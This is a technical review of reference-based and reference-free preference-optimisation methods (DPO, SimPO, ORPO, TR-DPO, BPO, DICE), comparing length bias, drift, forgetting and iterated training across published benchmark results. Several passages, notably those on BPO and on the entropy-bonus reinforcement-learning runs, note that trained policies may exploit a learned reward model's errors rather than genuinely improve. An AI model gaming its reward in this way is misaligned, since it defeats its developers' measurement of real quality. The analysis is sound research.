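### Why length needs a correction

Without a correction, a loss on total log-probability can make long answers more likely in general, as happened in the runs by Liu and colleagues. In the example with 200 and 400 tokens, training has to raise the longer answer's average token probability from 0.8 to 0.89 just to make it as likely as the shorter one.

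Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability, using held-out UltraFeedback answers written by other models. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. The starting model's correlation was close to that of standard SimPO. DPO falls in between because the reference cancels much, but not all, of the effect of length.

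A lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean shorter answers. SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 26% longer than DPO's for Mistral after SFT, 21% longer for Mistral Instruct and 13% longer for Llama 3 after SFT. Only Llama 3 Instruct wrote slightly shorter answers with SimPO. Dividing by length removes a bias in the loss, but the judge may still prefer longer answers, and the policy can learn that preference.

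Without division by length, Mistral Instruct, which was trained on its own pairs, gave answers that were 6% shorter on AlpacaEval 2 but 26% longer on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical prompts. Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages in the output of models trained without the division. CPO, which also uses total log-probabilities, produced answers about 50% longer than SimPO's on average. For Mistral Instruct, this raised CPO's raw win rate to 28.8, but its length-controlled score was only 23.8.

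Meng and colleagues also defend averaging by arguing that the average log-probability guides generation. After DPO, the preferred answer still had the lower average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly. This argument is weaker than the one about length. Some search methods rank candidate texts by their average log-probability, but when a model samples one token at a time, its chance of producing an answer depends on the total log-probability, not the average.

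### A likelihood term as the safeguard

In CPO and ORPO, the likelihood term is the main safeguard against degenerate answers, but it also trains the model to copy the preferred answers.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested the effect of ORPO's likelihood term on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback pairs written by other models. ORPO was designed to replace supervised fine-tuning, and it scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval 2 when used that way. It scored 13.4 when run after a separate round of supervised fine-tuning. When they kept that round but removed the likelihood term, the score rose to 24.1, slightly above DPO's 23.4. They show algebraically that ORPO's comparison already contains a term that raises the preferred answer's likelihood, so the explicit term is partly redundant.

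The trade-off also appears on self-generated pairs. When Meng and colleagues added a likelihood term to SimPO for Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 53.7 to 41.4. Its accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, compared with 68.7% before preference training. A likelihood term can therefore protect skills that the preference data don't cover, but the drop in AlpacaEval 2 score seems too large to accept if a lower learning rate would work too.

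### When every method gets the same tuning

SimPO's lead mostly disappears when researchers tune the methods more evenly. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave each method a separate round of supervised fine-tuning and tried at least six values of β and usually four learning rates for each. They also added a β to ORPO and removed its likelihood term. The chat columns below give length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores after training on UltraFeedback pairs. The mathematics columns give average accuracy on six tests after training on pairs of worked solutions from UltraInteract. The models being trained did not write the responses in either dataset.

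| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, chat | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO, modified | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SimPO's lead over DPO was 0.8 points, down from the 3.8 that Meng and colleagues reported for a similar model and the same kind of data. The best β for DPO was 0.003 on this model and 0.005 on Mistral 7B. Both are smaller than any value Meng and colleagues tried, so part of SimPO's original lead probably came from setting DPO's reference term too strong. The tuning still wasn't fully equal, because Gorbatovski and colleagues tried only one learning rate for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter model.

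DPO scored 1.3 points higher than SimPO on the mathematics tests, which is more than the variation between seeds (at most 0.4 points for these two methods). Correctness on these tests doesn't depend on a judge's taste, so this is some of the better evidence that the reference can help when the pairs come from other models.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that whether the loss uses a reference matters less than whether it compares the two answers directly. Losses that score each answer separately did worse with the larger models. Their study deliberately excluded online sampling, so it doesn't establish what happens when the policy writes its own pairs.

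Ahrabian and colleagues reached a similar result in a comparison that included length-normalised DPO. They trained Phi-3 Medium on fixed pairs from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset whose answers Phi-3 had not written, and scored its answers to other prompts with a reward model. At each method's best settings, the average scores for DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO were within 0.05 of each other. SimPO's answers beat DPO's 51.1% of the time and lost 47.5% of the time. Length-normalised DPO was almost exactly level with DPO. Its answers were 16% shorter than DPO's, and SimPO's were 23% shorter.

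Length-normalised DPO is a reasonable compromise when a dataset has a strong length bias. The Allen Institute for AI chose it for Tülu 3, a family of open models released in 2024. Zhao and colleagues also kept length normalisation in RainbowPO, which combines the parts of earlier methods that they found useful and has no likelihood term. Its reference is a mixture of the starting model and a constant margin, which they report works better than either part alone. If that result holds more widely, the reference margins contain some useful information that a constant can't supply.

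### Drift without a reference

The available measurements don't show much more drift with SimPO than with DPO. Meng and colleagues measured the KL divergence on held-out preferred answers from UltraFeedback and found it reasonably small for SimPO. A larger β reduced it for both methods, but more sharply for DPO. This test can miss changes in the kind of answer the policy now produces, because other models wrote the held-out answers.

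Ahrabian and colleagues measured drift on answers that the trained models generated. The KL divergence was 55.0 for the best DPO run, 26% lower for length-normalised DPO and 21% lower for SimPO, which has no reference model. These figures are sums over whole answers, and SimPO's answers were shorter. Dividing by average length gives about 0.46 per token for DPO, 0.40 for length-normalised DPO and 0.47 for SimPO. SimPO's lower total therefore came from its shorter answers, since it drifted about as much per token as DPO.

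Length-normalised DPO had the lowest drift by either measure, which fits the view that the reference offers some protection. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend it over SimPO for developers worried about moving too far from the starting model. DPO had the lowest drift when they compared the best tenth of runs rather than the single best, which they attribute to the many DPO runs that had barely learned anything.

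In runs on Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO formed one group, with a better balance between chat quality and KL divergence than methods that score each answer separately. Only DPO and IPO use a reference model, so it is hard to argue that a model trained with a well-tuned reference-free loss must drift further for the same gain in quality.

### Losses in mathematics and knowledge

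Better chat scores can hide damage to other abilities. Meng and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Who wrote the pairs | Before | DPO | SimPO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | Other models | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | Other models | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | The model itself | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 36.9 |
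| Llama 3 8B Instruct | The model itself | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 67.4 | 64.6 |

Neither using a reference nor training on self-generated data reliably prevented a loss. Llama 3 Instruct, trained on its own answers, lost 18.9 points with DPO, which has a reference, and 18.0 with SimPO, which doesn't. Mistral Instruct lost almost nothing with DPO but 5.2 points with SimPO. Cho and colleagues report a similar gap for Mistral Instruct, with 41.8% for DPO and 36.6% for SimPO.

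CPO and ORPO preserved Llama 3 Instruct's mathematical ability much better, but they improved its chat score by less than 3 points. Part of the reason may be that they changed the model less. General knowledge suffered less than mathematics. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3 Instruct lost 0.2 points with DPO and 1.4 with SimPO.

Users of the released Llama 3 SimPO models complained about this kind of damage, and Meng and colleagues responded by varying the learning rate. Llama 3 had written the pairs, and ArmoRM had labelled them. The mathematics and knowledge tests used a different format from the ones above, so the scores aren't directly comparable:

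| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Without a reference model, training at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the chat score by 18.6 points and lowered the mathematics score by 1.5. Doubling the learning rate to 10⁻⁶ increased the drop in mathematics to 21.1 points. This is the strongest evidence that a developer can control forgetting on self-generated pairs through the learning rate. It also shows that someone who chooses settings by chat score alone could easily select the model with the largest drop in mathematics.

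The effect depends on the model. Meng and colleagues repeated the process with Gemma 2 9B Instruct, again using pairs that the model wrote and ArmoRM labelled. SimPO raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1 to 72.4, and DPO raised it to 67.8. GSM8K and MMLU scores changed by no more than 1.2 points with either method, and SimPO did about as well at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ as at lower rates. Gemma was stable both with a reference (DPO) and without one (SimPO), which suggests that the reference had little to do with its stability.

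Preference training doesn't have to harm mathematical performance, since the Qwen models improved with it. Those models trained on pairs of worked solutions, whereas UltraFeedback's prompts cover many subjects and a general judge may reward style over correctness.

### Sensitivity to β and γ

Dropping the reference removes one source of difficulty but adds another setting to tune. Ahrabian and colleagues found SimPO and length-normalised DPO less sensitive to hyperparameters than DPO. DPO's win rate against SimPO was 47.5% when they compared each method's best run, and 44.3% when they compared 75th-percentile runs. But four of the five β values in their DPO search were 0.05 or higher, so many of the DPO runs may have had too strong a reference term.

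Across Gorbatovski and colleagues' six set-ups, the best β ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 for DPO (about 33-fold) and from 0.5 to 20 for SimPO (40-fold). The highest values came from mathematics, where SimPO worked best at β = 20 for both Qwen models. A developer moving to a new kind of data would have to tune either method again.

The target margin γ can also ruin a run. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on fixed pairs, separating those with small quality gaps from those with large ones. GPT-4 judged the results:

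| Pairs | β | γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| Large gaps | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that γ has to fit the size of the gaps in the data. But their comparison also changes β, and the target per token is γ/β. The three targets are 3, 1.5 and 0.5 with β = 2, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with β = 10. The collapse occurred only at the target of 3, which requires the average token in the preferred answer to be about 20 times as likely as the average token in the rejected one. Choosing γ/β first and then adjusting β would probably make SimPO easier to tune.

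β also controls which pairs matter. If the preferred answer already leads by 0.5 per token, the weight without γ is 0.076 at β = 5 but only 0.007 at β = 10. A larger β therefore moves training away from pairs that the policy ranks well and towards those it ranks wrongly, which carries the same risk of amplifying label noise as clipping does.

Label errors hurt SimPO's performance. When Cho and colleagues reversed a random 20% of the labels, Mistral 7B Instruct scored 25.1 on AlpacaEval 2, about six points below the average of their runs with the original labels. An automated judge's mistakes are often systematic, such as favouring a certain style, and could be harder to notice than random errors.

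### What dropping the reference saves

In Meng and colleagues' measurements on Llama 3 8B with eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory on each GPU. The savings are modest because dropping the reference removes only one forward pass from each training step. The policy still needs its own forward pass and a backward pass that takes roughly twice as much computation, so the time saved is at most about a quarter. The reference also uses less memory than the policy, because a frozen model needs no gradients or optimiser data.

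Storing the reference's log-probabilities before training frees the memory the reference model would otherwise occupy. This still takes one forward pass over the data, so it saves little time in a single one-epoch run. But the stored values work for any β, learning rate or number of epochs, so a developer who tries twelve settings on the same pairs runs the reference on them once rather than twelve times.

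For a fixed batch of self-generated pairs, saving compute and memory is a weak reason to drop the reference model. Both DPO and length-normalised DPO need only two numbers from it per pair, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Storing these lets the developer compare both losses with SimPO on the same data.

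## Repeated rounds, moving references and fully online training

Developers who train in repeated rounds, with new self-generated pairs each time, have to choose either the original model, π₀, or the latest policy as the reference for each round. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to describe the internal features of other models, the policy from one round of DPO writes the next round's pairs and serves as that round's reference.

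### How a moving reference weakens β

Suppose the judge's rewards stay the same and each round of training reaches the optimal policy. If π₀ remains the reference, that policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β) in every round. New samples don't change the optimal policy, although they help training reach it.

If the latest policy becomes the reference, each round multiplies the previous policy by exp(r/β):

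π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)
π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)
π_T ∝ π₀ · exp(Tr/β)

T rounds with coefficient β give the same final policy as one round with coefficient β/T, so five rounds at β = 0.1 act like one round at β = 0.02. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) derives this formula for a related method that refreshes its reference between rounds. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) shows that when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of e^(T/β).

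A developer can also penalise distance from both models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the penalty

β · KL(π‖π₀) + (β/η) · KL(π‖π_t)

where π_t is the latest policy and η sets the balance between the two terms. This equals a single KL penalty, with coefficient β(1 + 1/η), towards a blend of the two models. In DPO, the blend's margin would be η/(1 + η) times the original model's margin plus 1/(1 + η) times the latest policy's. With a constant reward, the policy then approaches the same optimum as with a fixed reference, but in smaller steps.

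The table returns to the example in which the starting model gives the only rewarded answer a probability of 0.10. It shows that answer's probability after each round at β = 0.5, with η = 1 for the double penalty:

| Round | Original model as reference | Latest policy as reference | Penalty towards both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
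| 5 | 0.45 | above 0.999 | 0.44 |

With a moving reference, repeated rounds keep shifting probability toward the highest-reward answers, and the policy settles only when they have all of it. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) derives the same one-round update but argues that repeating it brings the policy steadily closer to one proportional to exp(r). That can't be true in general, because from a uniform starting model with β = 1, the first round already produces that policy and the second moves past it to one proportional to exp(2r).

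New samples can help with either reference. Suppose a good answer has a 1% chance under the starting model, its reward is 1 higher than the other answers' rewards, and β is 0.5. The chance that eight samples include it rises from 8% at the start to 44% after one ideal round. Keeping π₀ as the reference doesn't prevent this gain, because the developer can still sample from the updated policy.

Fresh samples also make the fixed reference act more like the KL penalty in RLHF, because each new batch makes the gradient of the squared term in the DPO loss match the KL gradient again. If the latest policy is the reference, the squared term penalises only the policy's movement since the reference was last updated.

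Training rounds usually end well before they reach the ideal solution, so the choice of reference may matter less than the formula suggests. Suppose the first round raised the policy's margin by 20 on pairs like those in the second. At β = 0.1, the new pairs start with a weight of 0.12 if the reference is the original model and 0.50 if it is the latest policy. At β = 0.01, the weights are 0.45 and 0.50, so the two choices would lead to nearly the same training.

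### Updating the reference during a run

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) presents trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), which updates the reference model while training on a fixed set of preference pairs. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update sets the reference to a weighted average of the two models' parameters after every step, with weight α on the policy.

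They tested both kinds of update on two Llama 3 8B models, with α = 0.8 and τ = 32. Other models wrote the pairs for the model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct model wrote its own, with eight answers per prompt sampled once before training, and PairRM chose the best and worst. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores:

| Loss | Reference | Other models' pairs | The model's own pairs |
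|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| DPO | Soft update | 27.3 | 43.5 |
| DPO | Hard update | 27.7 | 42.8 |
| IPO | Fixed | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| IPO | Soft update | 29.5 | 43.6 |
| IPO | Hard update | 28.1 | 42.6 |

Moving the reference in DPO added about 9 points on other models' pairs but only about 3 on self-generated ones. The raw win rate on self-generated pairs rose by about 9 points, so much of the raw gain probably came from longer answers. On Arena-Hard, the changes of +2.1 and −0.2 were within the margin of error.

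The fixed-reference scores came from Meng and colleagues, who sampled five answers per prompt rather than eight, so the self-generated datasets differed. Their search also omitted the smaller values of β that later worked best for DPO. With one of those values, ordinary fixed-reference DPO scored 26.8 with the similar Llama 3.1 8B, so a smaller β could probably provide most of the gain on other models' pairs.

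The soft update in these runs nearly removes the reference. With α = 0.8, the reference trails the policy by only about 1.25 steps of movement, so every pair's weight stays near 1/2. DPO and IPO then push each pair in the same direction with nearly constant strength. This would explain why their scores on self-generated pairs differed by 4.7 points with a fixed reference but by only 0.1 with the soft update.

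Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that a moving reference does more than weaken β. They trained Pythia 2.8B on fixed human-judged dialogues at several values of β, and had GPT-4 score the answers to 150 provocative prompts. At low KL divergence from the original model, a fixed reference and TR-DPO, their moving-reference method, did about equally well. At higher divergence, quality fell sooner with the fixed reference, and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. This is evidence that distance from the starting model isn't harmful in itself.

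Their explanation is less convincing. They suggest that as a pair's weight fades, the loss becomes flat, which makes it hard to reverse an earlier fall in the preferred answer's probability. Resetting the reference restores the weight but doesn't change the direction of the step, so a preferred answer that is losing probability could lose it faster. In direct comparisons on dialogue with α = 0.6, TR-DPO beat DPO by 42.4% to 32.4% at 2.8 billion parameters but lost by 35.0% to 40.6% at 6.9 billion.

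### Using the model that wrote the pairs as the reference

Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *BPO* that the policy should stay close to whichever model wrote the current pairs, since its answers are the ones the judge has seen. They use that model as the reference and replace it whenever they collect new pairs.

They trained Gemma 2B on summaries and on two kinds of dialogue. Every method used the same number of pairs, β = 0.1 and three random seeds. The policy wrote both answers, and a reward model labelled them. The table gives win rates against the reference texts in the datasets:

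| Loss | Task | One batch, starting model as reference | New pairs every step, starting model as reference | New pairs every step, writer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Summaries | 72.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% |
| IPO | Summaries | 68.5% | 83.7% | 88.6% |
| SLiC | Summaries | 74.0% | 82.6% | 90.1% |
| DPO | All three tasks | 77.2% | 88.3% | 93.6% |
| IPO | All three tasks | 80.1% | 90.9% | 93.7% |
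| SLiC | All three tasks | 82.6% | 89.3% | 92.8% |

The reference does almost nothing in the runs in the last column, although that column looks like strong support for a well-chosen reference. If the reference is the current policy and each batch gets only one training step, Δθ equals Δref on every pair. The DPO gradient is then −(β/2) · ∇Δθ, and β only scales the step. For pairs sampled from the current policy, this is the gradient of ordinary reinforcement learning on the win rate, without a KL penalty. The policy stays close to the model that wrote the data simply because the method never reuses old data.

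IPO and SLiC have the same gradient as DPO in this case, apart from a constant factor. An optimiser such as Adam largely removes constant factors, so all three should train almost identically. On summaries, their scores differed by at most 1.5 points, compared with 6.5 points when the starting model was the reference. Xu and colleagues used five sets of small adapter weights (LoRA) and merged them, so the match may not have been exact.

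The gains are therefore stronger evidence for using fresh self-generated data than for using a reference model. They may also be overstated, because the same reward model was used to label the training pairs and to compute the final win rates. If the policy had learned to exploit the reward model's errors, the reported scores would have gone up.

Training was also fragile without a fixed reference. With one adapter instead of five, the runs that updated the reference at every step deteriorated quickly. Using a slowly moving average of the policy as the reference didn't help either, unless the average moved so slowly that it was practically fixed. This is some evidence that the original reference can protect a model from deteriorating even when all the answers are newly generated.

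To check whether a better reference explained the gains, Xu and colleagues used a much stronger model as the fixed reference instead of the starting model. This didn't reliably improve online DPO, which still did clearly worse than with the moving reference.

For developers who pay human judges, the most practical result came from collecting pairs in only two rounds. The total number of judgments stayed the same, but the second half compared answers from the partly trained policy, which also became the reference. The win rate rose from 72.0% to 80.2% on summaries and from 82.2% to 89.1% on helpful dialogue. Because the pairs and the reference changed together, separating their effects would require another run with the newer pairs and the original reference.

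### Errors that carry over between rounds

A moving reference carries errors forward, and they can build up quickly. If a judge's error gives a bad answer a reward 0.2 too high, one ideal round at β = 0.1 makes that answer about 7 times as likely as it should be, relative to the other answers. After five rounds with the same error, the factor is about 22,000 with a moving reference but still about 7 with the original reference.

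*TPMM-DPO* tests this problem on Llama 3.2 3B over three rounds. After each round, the policy wrote new answers and a reward model chose between them, with 10% of the labels deliberately reversed. Ordinary iterated DPO, which uses the latest policy as the reference, did best after the second round and then got worse. The paper's remedy is to average the parameters of all the policies so far and use the result as the next reference.

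With this averaged reference, the final win rate against the model from before preference training was 68.4%. It was 63.0% when the learned weights collapsed onto nearly a single policy and 64.8% when they were nearly equal. Averaging seems useful, but the listed comparisons don't include iterated DPO with the original model as a fixed reference, which would be the simplest way to stop errors building up.

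IPO loses its main protection in the same way. It limits how much the ratio between two answers' probabilities can grow to a factor of e^(1/τ) per round, so if the reference moves T times, the ratio can grow by a factor of e^(T/τ). *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that repeated training can push a policy towards extreme solutions when the judge ranks answers consistently and the sampling is highly on-policy. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy can instead keep oscillating between them. Less aggressive updates can guarantee stability.

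Repeated rounds can also amplify traits that no judge selected for. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) used a small seed dataset to give Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait, then ran further DPO cycles that treated a trained model's answers as the preferred ones. Two traits, labelled "lucky" and "bliss", grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous model, and some runs reached an extreme. The traits did not grow in this way when each cycle restarted from the original model. Continuing from the latest model normally changes both the starting point and the reference, so the reference may not have caused the growth.

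### When the model judges its own answers

A reference has another use when the policy also acts as the judge. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, start with a model that has already had one round of DPO. Their method, DICE, samples 16 answers to each prompt and scores each answer by

β · log(πθ(y|x)/πref(y|x)) − α · |y|

Here πref is the reference from the preceding DPO round, |y| is the answer's length in characters and α sets the length penalty. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. DPO trains the policy on these pairs with the latest policy as the new reference, and the process repeats.

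DICE needs a reference to label pairs. If it ranked answers by log πθ(y|x) alone, it would mostly favour short and conventional ones. Subtracting the reference's log-probability shows which answers became more likely during preference training, which is a better indication of what the original judge preferred.

On 500 pairs of a model's own answers, this score agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data. Under ideal conditions, though, the score equals the reward the model has already learned plus a constant for each prompt. It therefore adds no new information about people's preferences, and further rounds can only apply that reward to new answers and push the policy further towards it.

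The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores. For comparison, it includes further DPO on UltraFeedback pairs, which other models wrote:

| Training | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Zephyr 7B, round 2 | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Llama 3 8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback pairs, reference kept | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| UltraFeedback pairs, reference updated | 13.4 | 4.6 | 22.3 | 22.5 |
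| The model prompted to judge its own answers | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

The starting scores were 12.69 for Zephyr and 18.20 for Llama 3, so two rounds of DICE added 8.02 and 9.35 points. The first two rows directly compare keeping the reference with updating it, which is rare. After two rounds, Llama 3 scored 1.5 points higher with an updated reference than with the original one, and Zephyr scored 0.4 points lower. Zephyr's score collapsed in both cases, so new answers mattered much more than a new reference.

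DICE needs the length penalty because its scores favour long answers. Without it, preferred answers in the first round were 1,031 characters longer on average than rejected ones, and training would pass that bias to the next judge. Chen and colleagues choose α to bring the average length difference close to zero. For Zephyr, trained only on its own pairs, this raised the first-round score from 13.3 to 18.9. Doubling α cut the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876 and lowered the score to 14.4.

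The method also replays old preference data, because a model that trains only on its own preference labels may reinforce its errors and forget what it learned. The paper describes these data as human preferences, although GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels. Over two rounds, Zephyr did best when half the pairs were old. With the length penalty, replay added only 0.15 points in the first round, so most of its benefit probably came later.

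Neither addition sustained improvement over the long term. Chen and colleagues saw no continuous gains beyond three rounds and warn that a poorly trained implicit reward can make the whole process collapse.

### Reinforcement learning without a reference

Preference training can also be fully online, with the model writing new answers at every step. Çağatan and Akgün tested replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus in that setting. They used reinforcement learning rather than DPO because they wanted to know whether the objective behind SimPO also works online. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, scored the summaries with a learned reward model, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the results.

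The KL runs subtracted β · (log πθ − log πref) from each answer's reward. The entropy runs added a bonus of −β · log πθ/|y|, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by length stops the policy from increasing the bonus just by writing longer answers.

| Model | Learning rate | With the KL penalty | With the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 10⁻⁶ | Stable | Overoptimised |
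| Pythia 1B | 10⁻⁷ | Not run | Stable |
| Pythia 2.8B | 10⁻⁶ | Stable | Overoptimised |
| Pythia 2.8B | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Not run | Overoptimised |
| Pythia 6.9B | 10⁻⁶ | Stable | Overoptimised |
| Pythia 6.9B | 10⁻⁷ | Not run | Stable |

With the entropy bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting version at a learning rate 20 times lower than the one that worked with the KL penalty. Where low learning rates did work, the bonus wasn't the reason, since the 1-billion-parameter model did about as well with the bonus set to zero.

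Çağatan and Akgün explain the difference by how each term responds to drift. Suppose the policy learns to write a strange 50-token summary with a log-probability of −20 under the policy and −100 under the reference. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty takes 4 points off the summary's reward. The entropy bonus adds 0.02, and would add more if the summary were less likely under the policy, so only the reference provides a sign that the summary is unnatural.

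Measurements during training fit this account. In the entropy runs, the KL divergence between successive policies kept growing, even in those that looked healthy early on. Tightening the algorithm's limit on each update from 0.2 to 0.0001 didn't prevent the 2.8-billion-parameter model from overoptimising.

They also reversed the sign of the entropy term so that training penalised entropy, which should help if the bonus itself was harmful. The 1-billion-parameter model trained stably at 10⁻⁶ with two of the coefficients, and one of these runs had a win rate competitive with the KL penalty. But no coefficient gave stable improvement at 2.8 billion parameters. The bonus therefore seems to cause some of the trouble, but penalising entropy is not a reliable substitute for a reference.

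The experiment also compares a strong KL penalty with a weaker entropy bonus. For a 50-token summary, dividing the largest entropy coefficient, 0.5, by length gives 0.01 per unit of log-probability, a fifth of the KL coefficient. A stronger bonus probably wouldn't have helped, given the direction it pushes. Each setting also had only one run, on one task and one family of models, so it's hard to tell whether the 2.8-billion-parameter model is really less stable than the larger and smaller ones.

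These results don't transfer directly to DPO, whose pull towards the reference levels off as the policy drifts instead of growing. They are more relevant to the BPO runs that replaced the reference at every step, since those also had fresh answers, a learned judge and practically no reference. Xu and colleagues saw large gains in those runs, but measured them with the judge used for training. Çağatan and Akgün used a separate evaluator, which could detect a policy that had only learned to score well with the reward model.

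### Repeated rounds of SimPO

Training with a reference-free preference loss can also be repeated over several rounds. In the ideal case, a loss with neither a reference nor length normalisation has the same optimum in every round, so repeating it doesn't lower the effective β. But each round gives the policy more time to move towards that optimum, which doesn't depend on the starting model.

SimPO's constant target doesn't stop this movement when the policy has just generated the pairs. Two new answers from the same policy often have similar average log-probabilities, so a new pair starts with a weight of about 0.73 at γ = 1, however far the policy has already moved. On these pairs, SimPO therefore behaves much like DPO with a moving reference.

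*SelfCite* (2025), which trains models to cite the passages that support their answers, is an encouraging example. It used three rounds of SimPO. Before each new round, the updated model generated about 2,000 new examples, and an automatic reward chose the best answers. The largest improvement came in the first round, with smaller gains in the next two. The reward measures citation quality rather than general style, which may make it harder to exploit than a chat judge. Three short rounds are also too few to show whether SimPO would stay stable over a long run.

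Longer training can end in vocabulary collapse, in which a single token becomes far too likely almost everywhere. *ECHO* (2026) studies this problem using fixed UltraFeedback pairs written by other models. Llama 2 7B didn't collapse in the standard number of steps with either SimPO or ordinary DPO. With training three times as long and all the parameters updated, SimPO crossed the paper's collapse threshold at step 3,000.

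In that study, length-normalised DPO collapsed within the standard number of steps at β = 0.2 and below, even though it uses a reference. On a 300-token answer, β = 0.2 after averaging is equivalent to about 0.0007 in ordinary DPO, so the pull towards the reference was very weak. The starting model also mattered, since no token came close to the threshold when SimPO started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning.

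Self-generated data may add to the risk in later rounds. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that online training is more prone to collapse because a policy that writes less varied answers also produces less varied training data. A judge can correct new mistakes in fresh samples, but it doesn't see the kinds of answers that the policy has stopped writing. A fixed reference still gives those answers some probability, and old pairs that a developer mixes back in can still contain them.
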